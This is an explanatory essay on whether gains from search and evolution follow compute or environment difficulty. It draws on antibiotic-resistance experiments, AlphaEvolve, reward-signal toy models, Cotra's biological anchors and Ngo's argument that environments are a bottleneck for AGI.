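# Do capability gains from search and evolution follow computing power or the difficulty of the environment?

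## Search, selection and the two things that could limit them

Search is any process that generates candidates, tests them and uses the results to choose the next candidates. Selection is search that keeps or copies better-scoring variants more often than others. Natural selection is the oldest example, but engineers have built others. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. In evolutionary program search, a computer alters pieces of code and keeps the versions that run best. These processes have produced antibiotic-resistant bacteria and new algorithms without anyone designing the result in detail. It is less clear what determines how large their gains are. A search may stop improving because it has run too few trials, or because nothing in its environment rewards a better candidate.

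### A dish of bacteria and a database of programs

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, grew the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* on a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. The dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim rose from zero in the outermost bands to 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the amount that stops an ordinary strain from growing, with the highest dose in the centre. The bacteria swam and multiplied until they reached a dose that stopped their growth. The front stalled there until a mutant appeared that could grow at that dose, and its descendants spread into the next band. After ten days they had spread across the band with the highest dose, and samples from it showed a 10,000-fold rise in resistance. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025) reports a rerun with two other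 antibiotics, in which the bacteria reached a band at 1,000 times the inhibitory dose in 9 days with one and 13 days with the other.

In the dish, a mutant is the variant, growth in the next band is the test, and cell division does the copying. This copying does not always spread the most resistant mutants. Baym and colleagues found highly resistant mutants trapped behind the front by less resistant relatives that had got there first. When the researchers moved some of these mutants ahead of the front by hand, the mutants grew at doses that the bacteria at the front could not survive.

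The AI case has the same three parts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that scores any program automatically. The system draws an earlier program from its database and shows it, with a few others for inspiration, to a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which proposes an edit. The system then runs the edited program and stores it with its score. The edited program is the variant, the user's function is the test, and the database does the copying by supplying parents for later rounds. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years.

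Google Cloud has since put AlphaEvolve on general sale, but the same method also works in a much simpler system. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single Python script that keeps the best program so far, has a language model propose one change per round and checks the result with an independent verifier. The script broke ten circle-packing records for a total of $28.

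### Compute, environment and what "richer" can mean

In this question, capability is a function of two inputs, compute and the environment. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on a search, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The environment is everything outside the searcher that sets its tasks, responds to its actions and scores the result. For AlphaEvolve, that is the user's problem and scoring function, and for the bacteria, it is the dish. Bacteria do no arithmetic, so their closest equivalent of compute is the number of mutants a population produces. Baym and colleagues made their dish large partly to increase that number.

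Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Suppose an AI company has poor training tasks. If compute and environment are substitutes, the company can compensate by buying more chips. If they are complements, more chips will help very little until somebody builds better tasks. The same two inputs can be substitutes over one range and complements over another.

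*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a clear case of complements. Its experiments separately varied the number of environments in which a language model trained and the number of tasks, and adding tasks brought almost no improvement when environments were few. Both quantities describe the environment, though, so the result does not settle how compute behaves. The dish experiment offers a hint about compute. Several lineages of bacteria acquired a fault in a gene for proofreading DNA and from then on mutated faster. They ended up with more than 60 mutations each, while the others had fewer than 12, yet they reached the highest dose at roughly the same time. This is only a hint, because a higher mutation rate is not the same as a larger population and most of the extra mutations seem to have been neutral.

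"A richer environment" is an ambiguous phrase, because it can refer to any of three properties:

- **Difficulty** is how much ability a task demands before it pays out, relative to what the searcher can already do. The same task can be hopeless for a beginner and trivial for an expert.
- **Diversity** is how many different worlds, rules and tasks the searcher meets.
- **The information in the reward signal** is how much the returned score reveals. The signal can be a bare pass or fail, or graded feedback on every step.

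Difficulty and diversity are different properties, though people often confuse them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, give the example of a program that generates endless puzzles by making its lists longer or its networks larger. The puzzles get harder, but they share a few templates and a few ways to go wrong, and a model that has mastered those can stop learning. Diversity also has degrees. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a new task, which changes the goal, from a new environment, which changes the interaction itself, such as which actions exist and what they do. Difficulty and diversity also seem to have different effects. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents that operate a computer by typed commands, says that well-matched difficulty leaves the agent something to learn and that diversity makes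 its skill general. Engineers can now vary such properties one at a time. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, built a task generator with separate controls for tools, tasks and databases, and trained 849 models on its output.

### A lock with a 20-bit code

A toy example shows how much can depend on the reward signal alone. A lock has a hidden 20-bit code, and all 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) possible codes are equally likely.

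Suppose first that the lock opens for the full code and otherwise gives no response. A wrong guess with 19 correct bits then looks the same as a wrong guess with none. Guessing at random, without keeping track of earlier guesses, takes 1,048,576 tries on average. Never repeating a guess halves the figure to about 524,000. No method can do better, because each failure rules out one code and reveals nothing else. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, sets out the proof that with |S| possible codes, the best achievable average is (|S| + 1)/2. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that, as a result, no hill-climber or evolutionary algorithm can avoid needing exponentially many guesses.

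If the lock now displays the number of correct bits after each test, a searcher can set the bits one at a time. It enters twenty zeros and gets a score, say 9. It then changes the first bit to 1, keeping the change if the score rises to 10 and reversing it if the score falls to 8. Repeating this for every bit takes at most 21 tests, one for the opening code and twenty for the changes. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) proves the same bound, n + 1 tests for n bits, for a strategy that stores only two codes at a time. Blind mutation also does well, needing just under 60 tests on average when the searcher flips one random bit per test and keeps the change unless the score drops.

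| Length of code | Pass or fail, random guesses (average) | Pass or fail, no repeats (average) | Count of correct bits shown (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 512.5 | 11 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 524,288.5 | 21 |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | about 550 billion | 41 |
| 60 bits | about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | about 5.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 61 |

Compute can therefore stand in for a missing signal, but the amount needed doubles with every bit. A machine that makes a million random guesses a second opens the silent 20-bit lock in about a second, so compute is a good substitute up to that length. The silent 40-bit lock takes nearly two weeks, and the 60-bit lock takes some 36,500 years. The table also shows that difficulty and information have separate effects. The graded 40-bit lock has twice as many bits to get right as the silent 20-bit one, yet it opens in 41 tests instead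 of half a million.

Real training can follow the same arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model that must get H reasoning steps right when correct chains are rare, in *Save the Good Prefix*. Learning takes at least about 2<sup>H</sup>/H samples if only the final answer is rewarded, but about H samples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, if correct early steps are rewarded too. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples versus 20. The theorem applies to an idealised tree of steps, but partial progress is common in practice. Of 3,000 failed answers the researchers examined, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error.

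A task that is too hard gives no signal. In a standard training method that Liu and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every difference is zero and the model does not change, however much compute the attempts used. Similarly, when Baym and colleagues placed a band with no drug directly beside one at 3,000 times the inhibitory dose, no lineage of their bacteria got across. A band of intermediate strength between them made the crossing possible, unless that band was too strong. A wider front of bacteria would supply more mutations, as Baym and colleagues point out, so a big enough population might conceivably cross without the intermediate band. The lock example suggests that the population needed could grow very fast with the size of the jump.

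Every fixed task also has a ceiling, the level beyond which it no longer distinguishes a better searcher from a worse one. Once a searcher has found the code that opens a lock, for example, further tests can't raise its score. Scoring speed as well would create a new environment. AlphaEvolve may already have reached some ceilings. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems, and on about 75% of them it matched the best known answer without beating it. They think many of those answers are probably optimal, in which case further search couldn't improve the score. A flat learning curve is weaker evidence of a ceiling because the searcher may be stuck. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau also usually appears only late in training, at more compute than most runs reach.

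Xu and colleagues' training system guards against both failures. It makes puzzles harder when the model's success rate rises above a target and easier when it falls below. It drops an environment if the model has scored zero there for five steps in a row, or has spent five steps at the highest difficulty available. Dropped environments return to the pool, because a puzzle that was too hard earlier may be about right once the model is stronger.

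The lock example leaves out the diversity of problems and the searcher's prior knowledge, which both matter a great deal elsewhere. A searcher that has opened one lock has learned one code, and only practice on many locks could reward it for learning the general method of changing one bit at a time. Someone who already knows half of the silent lock's 20 bits has only 1,024 codes left to try, and finds the right one after 512.5 tests on average. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated a related effect in organisms with 20 genes, where only one combination of settings gave any advantage. Evolution alone never solved the problem. When some genes left their setting open, so that each organism could try out combinations during its life, organisms that started close to the answer tended to find it and leave more offspring. The population then found the answer with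 far fewer than 2<sup>20</sup> organisms. Each organism could run many trials during its life, however, so the total number of tests was not necessarily lower.

AlphaEvolve provides tentative modern evidence of the same kind. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from stronger ones. AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context and feedback, so we can't attribute the drop in samples to stronger models alone.

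This question matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster. If gains depend mainly on compute, the supply of chips sets the pace of the loop. But if they depend on the environment, AI researchers could have all the chips they want and still run short of problems worth learning from.

There are three competing views of what drives capability gains from search and evolution. The first is that gains follow the amount of computation, and the second is that they follow the difficulty of the environment. The third is that gains depend mainly on the searcher itself and compound, because a better searcher is also better at producing the next improvement.

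## The view that gains follow the amount of computation

Proponents of the first view think computation is the scarce input. They accept that a search needs an environment, but think a good enough one is usually available or easy to build, so that over the long run capability follows the number of operations performed. They cite as evidence the history of AI research and the animals that natural selection has produced.

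### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of the view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) wrote that "general methods that leverage computation" have clearly been the most effective in 70 years of AI research, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He argued that researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation were fixed, which leaves building in what people know about the problem as the only way to improve a program. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it outperform those that can't.

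Sutton took his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, successful Go programs also relied on massive search, and they learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers started with hand-designed notions such as edges and cylinders, and later replaced them with neural networks that had very few built-in assumptions. Each time, by Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping, and finally got in the way. Search and learning seemed to him the two methods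 that "scale arbitrarily" with computation.

This pattern comes from well-chosen cases, and nobody ran a controlled comparison. It also compares computation with human knowledge built into the searcher, not with the difficulty of the environment. In all four fields the environment was already good. Chess and Go have exact rules, take very little computation to simulate and end in an unambiguous result, and speech recognition had huge sets of recordings to learn from. So the essay is strong evidence that computation beats hand-coding when the environment is adequate, but weak evidence about what happens when it isn't. Search does scale with computation on the lock that gives no response to a wrong code, but each additional bit in the code doubles the computation needed.

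### The ladder of neuron counts

A second argument compares AI with animal brains. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested judging AI by what evolution achieved with each tenfold increase in a brain's computing power. The steps run roughly from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. The blogger Scott Alexander ranked animals similarly by neuron count in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*. He concluded that AIs that work like animal brains should gain ability "linearly-ish" with computing power, which he estimated grows tenfold every 5 to 12 years.

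| Animal | Neurons (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Ant | 250,000 |
| Honeybee | 1 million |
| Frog | 16 million |
| Pigeon | 310 million |
| Dog | 2.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 250 billion |

The elephant, in the bottom row, is the problem for this view. It has about three times as many neurons as a person, but Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* describes its behaviour as less complex and flexible than ours. The traditional reply is that brain size matters only relative to body size, because a big body takes a big brain to run. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), which carries Alexander's essays in audio, rejects this reply because elephants have the same number of limbs as mice and control them in much the same way, and because the animal with the largest brain for its body is a shrew.

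A better reply is to count only the neurons in the cerebral cortex. According to Alexander's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count*, on Astral Codex Ten, this number predicts animal intelligence better than brain size, the ratio of brain to body, or most other measures. It accounts for why crows and parrots are very clever despite their tiny brains, which are packed with tiny neurons. It also accounts for elephants, which have most of their neurons in the cerebellum and fewer than humans in the cortex.

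The repair is plausible, but it risks picking whichever part of the brain puts the animals in the expected order. Pilot whales, which by some counts have more cortical neurons than people, are a problem for the cortical measure too. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) came closer to an independent test. In it, 83 people read anonymous descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild. Two were a bird and a primate with similar neuron counts, and the others were a bird and a primate with twice as many. On the whole, participants judged the second pair more intelligent. This is some evidence that the relationship holds across differently built brains, although four animals is a very small sample and participants based their judgments largely on tool use.

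A deeper problem is that the ladder measures the computing power of a finished brain, not the amount of search that produced it, and the two don't increase together. Ants and humans descend from the same early animals, so both lineages have been evolving for equally long. Insects have also had vastly larger populations, so if the amount of search determined intelligence, they should be more intelligent than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that the world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects with up to 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total, whereas before agriculture there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> humans, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons in total.

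The difference seems to have been whether a larger brain was worth having. Shulman and Bostrom point out that extra intelligence can use more energy and delay maturity, and that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough for better learning to help. A defender of the compute view can answer that engineers don't face this obstacle, since they can pay for the bigger brain. That's a fair answer about size, but Alexander himself does not claim that size is enough. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he treats both brains and AI models as blobs of neural network, and says a blob performs better with greater size and with two things other than compute: cleverer arrangement and more training data.

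### Running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom's paper deals with the search itself. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both researchers on the long-term future of AI, set out what they call the argument from evolutionary algorithms:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much optimisation as natural selection carried out in our past.
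4. Therefore, before long, evolutionary algorithms will produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human brains, so most planets with life would eventually evolve comparable brains. The second premise is less secure than it looks, because only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have observers who can consider the question.

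The third premise is about compute, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to put numbers on it. They assumed that an evolutionary algorithm would have to simulate the nervous systems of the creatures it was testing. Giving every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and a realistic electrical model takes about 1.2 million. More detailed models could add another three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and coarser ones could save two or three. To squeeze a billion years of this into one year, a computer would need to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. (Their listed inputs actually put the low end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>.)

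The fastest supercomputer of the day performed 10<sup>16</sup> floating-point operations per second. Computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude and just reach the bottom of the range. Shulman and Bostrom called the requirement "severely out of reach".

Shulman and Bostrom did not think engineers would need as much computation as evolution used, because natural selection is a wasteful way to get intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as immune systems that could keep up with evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Evolution also gets stuck on designs that are better than their neighbours but worse than distant alternatives, where an engineer would notice and change the search. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10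 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way of telling which. They therefore left the third premise unproven and relied on a looser argument, that if blind evolution could solve the problem, it can't be extremely difficult for engineers, who are free to solve it some other way.

### The evolution anchor

Eight years later Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same idea in a forecast. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, roughly one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She used several quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The largest was the total computation performed by animal nervous systems from the first neurons to modern humans.

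| Quantity | Cotra's figure |
|---|---|
| Animals alive at a typical moment, taking nematode worms as the average | about 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Operations per second in each worm's nervous system | about 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Operations per second in all of them | about 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Time since the first neurons (600 million years) | about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds |
| Total | about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

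Cotra bases her estimate on worms because they have probably been about as numerous throughout evolutionary history, while humans are recent. Even today's seven billion people, at her estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, together perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second, slightly fewer than the worms. Shulman and Bostrom's range, multiplied by the seconds in their year of running time, comes to between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations in total, so Cotra's figure falls towards the lower end of theirs.

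Cotra was sceptical that 10<sup>41</sup> was the most informative anchor, and gave it only a 10% weight in her forecast. She used it mainly as a loose upper limit. Her other anchors ran from about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, based on what a human brain computes while growing up, to about 10<sup>38</sup>. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolutionary amount or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, assuming developers already had the necessary data and environments.

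One of her reasons for confidence was AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than the nervous systems of evolving animals together performed in one second. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, something like tiny jellyfish. This supports the anchor as an upper limit. It also shows that capability depends on much more than the number of operations, since the same number produced far more when a better learning method was applied to a well-defined game. The comparison is loose because AlphaStar can't do most of what even a simple animal does, but the gap is very large.

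The arithmetic behind Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> figure has held up reasonably well. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, a project from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated an upper bound of about 2 × 10<sup>40</sup>, a fifth of Cotra's number. They warned that some inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the closeness of the two results is not very reassuring.

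The wider forecast did worse. Cotra's central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which no longer seemed plausible by 2026, when Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Cotra had predicted the growth of computing power fairly well, including most of the enormous spending on data centres, but she underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected better algorithms to make each operation about 1.3 times as productive every year, and the real figure was about 3. Her model and a later extension of it implied that "effective compute", the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With corrected inputs, the extended model gives a date around 2030. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup>, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10<sup>41</sup>.)

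Both sides can use this result. AI improved smoothly as effective compute grew, as the compute view predicts and some of Cotra's critics doubted. But effective compute also includes the quality of the searcher. It grew 10.7-fold a year, with 3.6-fold coming from more computing power and 3-fold from better algorithms, so algorithms supplied a little under half of the growth in orders of magnitude. The improvement therefore can't be credited to hardware alone.

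The anchor also matters less than it used to. One reply in *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* points out that brains were once the only intelligent systems available for comparison, but today's AIs are near or above human level at many skills. Researchers can now measure directly how those skills change with resources, and scaling curves for reinforcement learning are better evidence on this question than evidence from worms.

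### The cost of the world

The anchor counts only the computation inside animals' brains. In August 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022), that neurons respond to stimuli, so rerunning the evolution of brains would also require simulating the world that stimulates them. Even a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board. An evolving animal needs ground, weather, food and predators, which existed in nature but would have to be computed in a simulation.

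How much computation simulating the environment adds depends on how detailed it has to be. Using 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second for the environment would raise the total by less than half. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second for every 10-by-10-metre square, about what a good graphics card can do, and enough for a detailed video-game landscape covering the whole planet. But it leaves each of the 10<sup>21</sup> worms only 4,000 operations per second for everything it touches and smells. If simulating the physics around each worm took 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, about what a modest graphics card can do, the total would rise to about 10<sup>48</sup>. Simulating the world atom by atom would take more computation than any conceivable computer could perform.

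Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had considered how much computation the environment would need and thought it would probably be small. Supplying text, code and images takes almost no computation compared with running a large model. Game-playing programs used roughly as much computation as the games they played, and she saw no reason why the computation for environments would have to grow faster than that for the AIs inside them. Where the environment consists of other intelligent agents, these can be copies of the model in training. Similarly, much of an animal's environment is other animals, and the anchor already counts their brains, though not their bodies. Cotra was less sure about rich simulated worlds than about text, but still thought running the model would probably take more computation than running the world. She was not confident that environments needing very little computation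 would be enough to train a transformative model. If they aren't, the computation for the environment matters more, and it is hardest to dismiss in a rerun of evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom gave the more general reply a decade before Sempere wrote. They saw no reason for the best environment for evolving intelligence to resemble nature closely. Most of nature's detail is probably irrelevant to reasoning, and some of it works against intelligence. An engineer could choose an abstract world that rewards general problem-solving over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, with tests that gradually get harder. A good test might also judge a creature's competence in far fewer operations than simulating its whole life would take. Cotra adds that survival in the wild is a very noisy measure of ability, and that an artificial environment could test the desired behaviour with much less noise.

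The reply is a good answer to the demand for a faithful copy of the Earth. Nobody has shown how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence, but the sceptic has no evidence that it must be anything like as complex as ours. The reply also weakens the compute view, however, because difficulty that rises in small steps and a cleaner reward signal are properties of the environment. Here they account for part of the 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that might separate the computation evolution used from what an engineer would need. If better environments accounted for even five of those orders, they would match more than 33 years of hardware progress at the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

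## The view that gains follow what the environment demands

On the second view, capability gains are limited by a lack of environments that reward greater ability. More computation makes a searcher better at whatever its environment rewards, and proponents think most environments reward only limited ability.

The weak form of this view is that the environment determines which abilities appear. The strong form adds that the environment limits how far those abilities develop, so a better brain or a faster computer in the same environment would gain almost nothing. The weak claim does not imply the strong one, because an environment can shape what a searcher learns even when the searcher is far from any limit the environment sets. This is easy to miss because the same examples illustrate both claims.

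### What a mind is for

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) stated a version of the weak claim and called it the environmental complexity thesis. It holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with complex surroundings. For example, remembering where it ate yesterday helps an animal whose food moves around in a pattern, but not one whose food is always in the same place. Complexity here means variety in the conditions an organism meets, so it is closer to environmental diversity than to difficulty.

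Bacteria provide some support for the thesis. Signalling proteins let a bacterium detect and respond to conditions, and microbiologists treat the number encoded in its genome as a sign of how complex its surroundings are. Pamela Lyon uses this as evidence for the thesis in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, but warns that the number of proteins does not always reliably indicate how complex the behaviour is.

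Matt Grove applies this view to human evolution. Human brains tripled in size while our ancestors' surroundings became much more varied. Standard theory predicts that varied surroundings favour organisms that breed fast, yet bigger brains and bodies must have slowed human breeding. This is less puzzling if bigger brains were themselves a way of coping with the variety. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one correlation in one lineage.

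Godfrey-Smith later decided that he had been wrong to present the thesis as an "outside-in" explanation, in which the environment sets the demands and the organism adapts to them. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he said that influence runs both ways, because an organism's traits and past behavior often determine which parts of the environment matter to it. A hard-shelled nut is a problem worth solving only for an animal that has some chance of cracking it. Looking back on the book in 2017, he still saw value in the thesis, but not as a purely external explanation. The correction weakens the strong claim more than the weak one, because if a more capable organism finds more uses for intelligence in the same surroundings, those surroundings don't set a fixed limit on its capability.

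### Easy paths and hard paths

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asked how readily a training environment would produce AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He assumed a neural network big enough to be an AGI if its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, had the right values, so the question was whether training would find those values.

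He framed this in terms of the loss landscape. Loss measures how badly a network does on its training task. The landscape is like a map where each place is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. Training starts at one place and takes small steps downhill. It can end up in a local minimum, a hollow where every small step leads up, even though there is much lower ground elsewhere.

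Ngo asked how much lower this landscape is where the AGIs are, and whether its slopes lead there or deep hollows lie in the way. If a narrow specialist scores about as well as a general reasoner, the environment does not favor the general reasoner. Even an environment that strongly favors general reasoners may offer training no workable route to them. In the antibiotic dish with a drug-free band right beside one at 3,000 times the inhibitory dose, resistance would have been a huge advantage, but no lineage got across.

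Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments do well on both counts. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among complex ones made up of many separate tasks, and most training will get stuck at narrow skills unless the environment has particular features nobody has yet identified. Ngo was unsure which was right, but found the hard paths hypothesis plausible enough to push back his expected date for AGI.

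He accepted Sutton's bitter lesson but drew a different conclusion from it. If researchers build very little knowledge into their models, what the models learn has to come from what they train on. So the argument that the compute view relies on also implies that the environment matters more.

His main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a program that played the game superbly and could do nothing else. Neural networks learn what the feedback rewards, and large ones can memorise the answers even when the feedback is random. A score always comes from a specific task, so researchers cannot directly reward a model for doing well on tasks it has never seen. The games are good evidence that difficulty alone does not produce generality, since beating the world champion at Go is extremely difficult.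 They are weaker evidence that the right environments are rare, because each game is an unusually narrow environment.

Human evolution is the obvious counterexample, since nobody designed the African savannah to produce general intelligence. But it has the same problem as Shulman and Bostrom's second premise, because only environments that produced intelligence contain anyone who can ask how it arose. Ngo also listed features of our ancestors' lives that may have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, dexterous fingers and vocal ability. If general intelligence required all of these at once, a designer would struggle to reproduce the combination.

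### Free brains for every animal

Ngo's thought experiment bears directly on the ladder of neuron counts. Ngo imagines giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, while its brain keeps its present size and weight and uses no energy. The animal's body stays in its current form, so only the structure and content of the brain can evolve. Ngo asks how many species would become generally intelligent if they evolved under these conditions for a hundred million years or so, with humans kept away.

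The set-up removes the usual explanation for why animals aren't more intelligent, that a big brain is too great a burden. If easy paths to high intelligence are common, many species should reach it. Ngo expected nearly all of them to gain narrow skills that suit their way of life, but most never to develop advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much. Others can't handle complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so well that further intelligence would bring no benefit.

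Nobody can run this experiment, and the nearest natural case, elephants, doesn't help much. One reader of the post noted that elephants are social and long-lived, can manipulate objects and have huge brains. Ngo replied that their failure to become as intelligent as humans is not very informative, because if they had succeeded, they would now be wondering why primates had failed. His argument depends on the judgement that they wouldn't have become that intelligent.

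The view then rests on an intuition, though some biologists share it. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, Anna Dornhaus argues that life on other planets may well evolve into good problem-solvers that learn and use tools, but is less likely to evolve minds like ours. Even Christiano, who proposed the ladder, thinks that the target of selection matters. In a later discussion, Ngo attributed most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to what evolution selected for, and called this a more specific version of Christiano's claim that chimpanzee evolution did not mainly select for things like developing technology.

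If Ngo's guess about the animals is right, it supports the weak claim but not the strong one. The animals would have stopped improving because nothing rewarded them for becoming general, and a different reward might lead them to improve again.

### Did anyone ever run out of environments?

A commenter under Ngo's post objected that environments were not what was holding researchers back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed to solve Go because they lacked a program that implemented the rules, and that researchers stuck on the hardest Atari games did not need more Atari games. GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year, had not completed even one full pass through its training text. And whenever AI mastered one set of tasks, plenty of unsolved ones remained.

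Ngo answered that this evidence didn't address his question, which was whether different environments would bring AGI closer. Progress on Go itself obviously didn't need a better Go environment. He asked whether anyone would know what to train on if the field had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. He conceded that the case for environments already being a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker than the case for them being one in the coming decades.

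GPT-3 was a bigger problem for Ngo's view, because it had learned only to predict text yet could do a surprising range of things. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had summarised Ngo's post for a newsletter. The hard paths hypothesis had been one of his main reasons for expecting AGI later than many of his colleagues did. After GPT-3, he thought it more likely that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard, and he shortened his forecast. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

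Neither of them gave up the view entirely. Ngo thought that GPT-3 arguably couldn't reason, and that progress from training on text alone might well level off before a model could. If so, GPT-3 resembled the chess and Go programs, though less clearly. Another commenter blamed the network's design and thought a better network would learn to reason from the same text. Shah doubted this, because training is unlikely to produce reasoning in a model that can do the task well without it.

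Later models have partly settled this. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Chris Barber and JS Denain traced the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and models trained this way began to work through problems in steps that look like reasoning. The new ability appeared with new tasks, as Ngo and Shah would have predicted, but also with a lot more computation, so the episode doesn't separate the effects of the two inputs.

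But the tasks that worked were textbook problems and broken software, which reproduced almost nothing on Ngo's list, and this counts against the hard paths hypothesis. His question about 10,000 times the computing power also has a partial answer. At 3.6-fold a year, the growth rate in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, computing power multiplies about 2,000 times in six years, and researchers found uses for it, first with more text and then with more tasks.

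However, people wrote the text. A model that learns from the internet therefore starts with the products of several thousand years of general intelligence, including language, arithmetic and explanations of how to reason. Engineers who had the internet had an easy path, but nobody yet knows how common easy paths are for a search that starts from nothing, as evolution did.

### Environments as a budget item

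By 2026 the commenter's point that nobody was short of environments was no longer true. Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them, and concluded that creating tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to make. One company estimates that a lab then spends about $2,400 on computation to train on it, so a bad task can waste more than it cost to make.

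Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time, and a lab might discard a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Mathematics problems are cheap to produce, but one founder said that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities.

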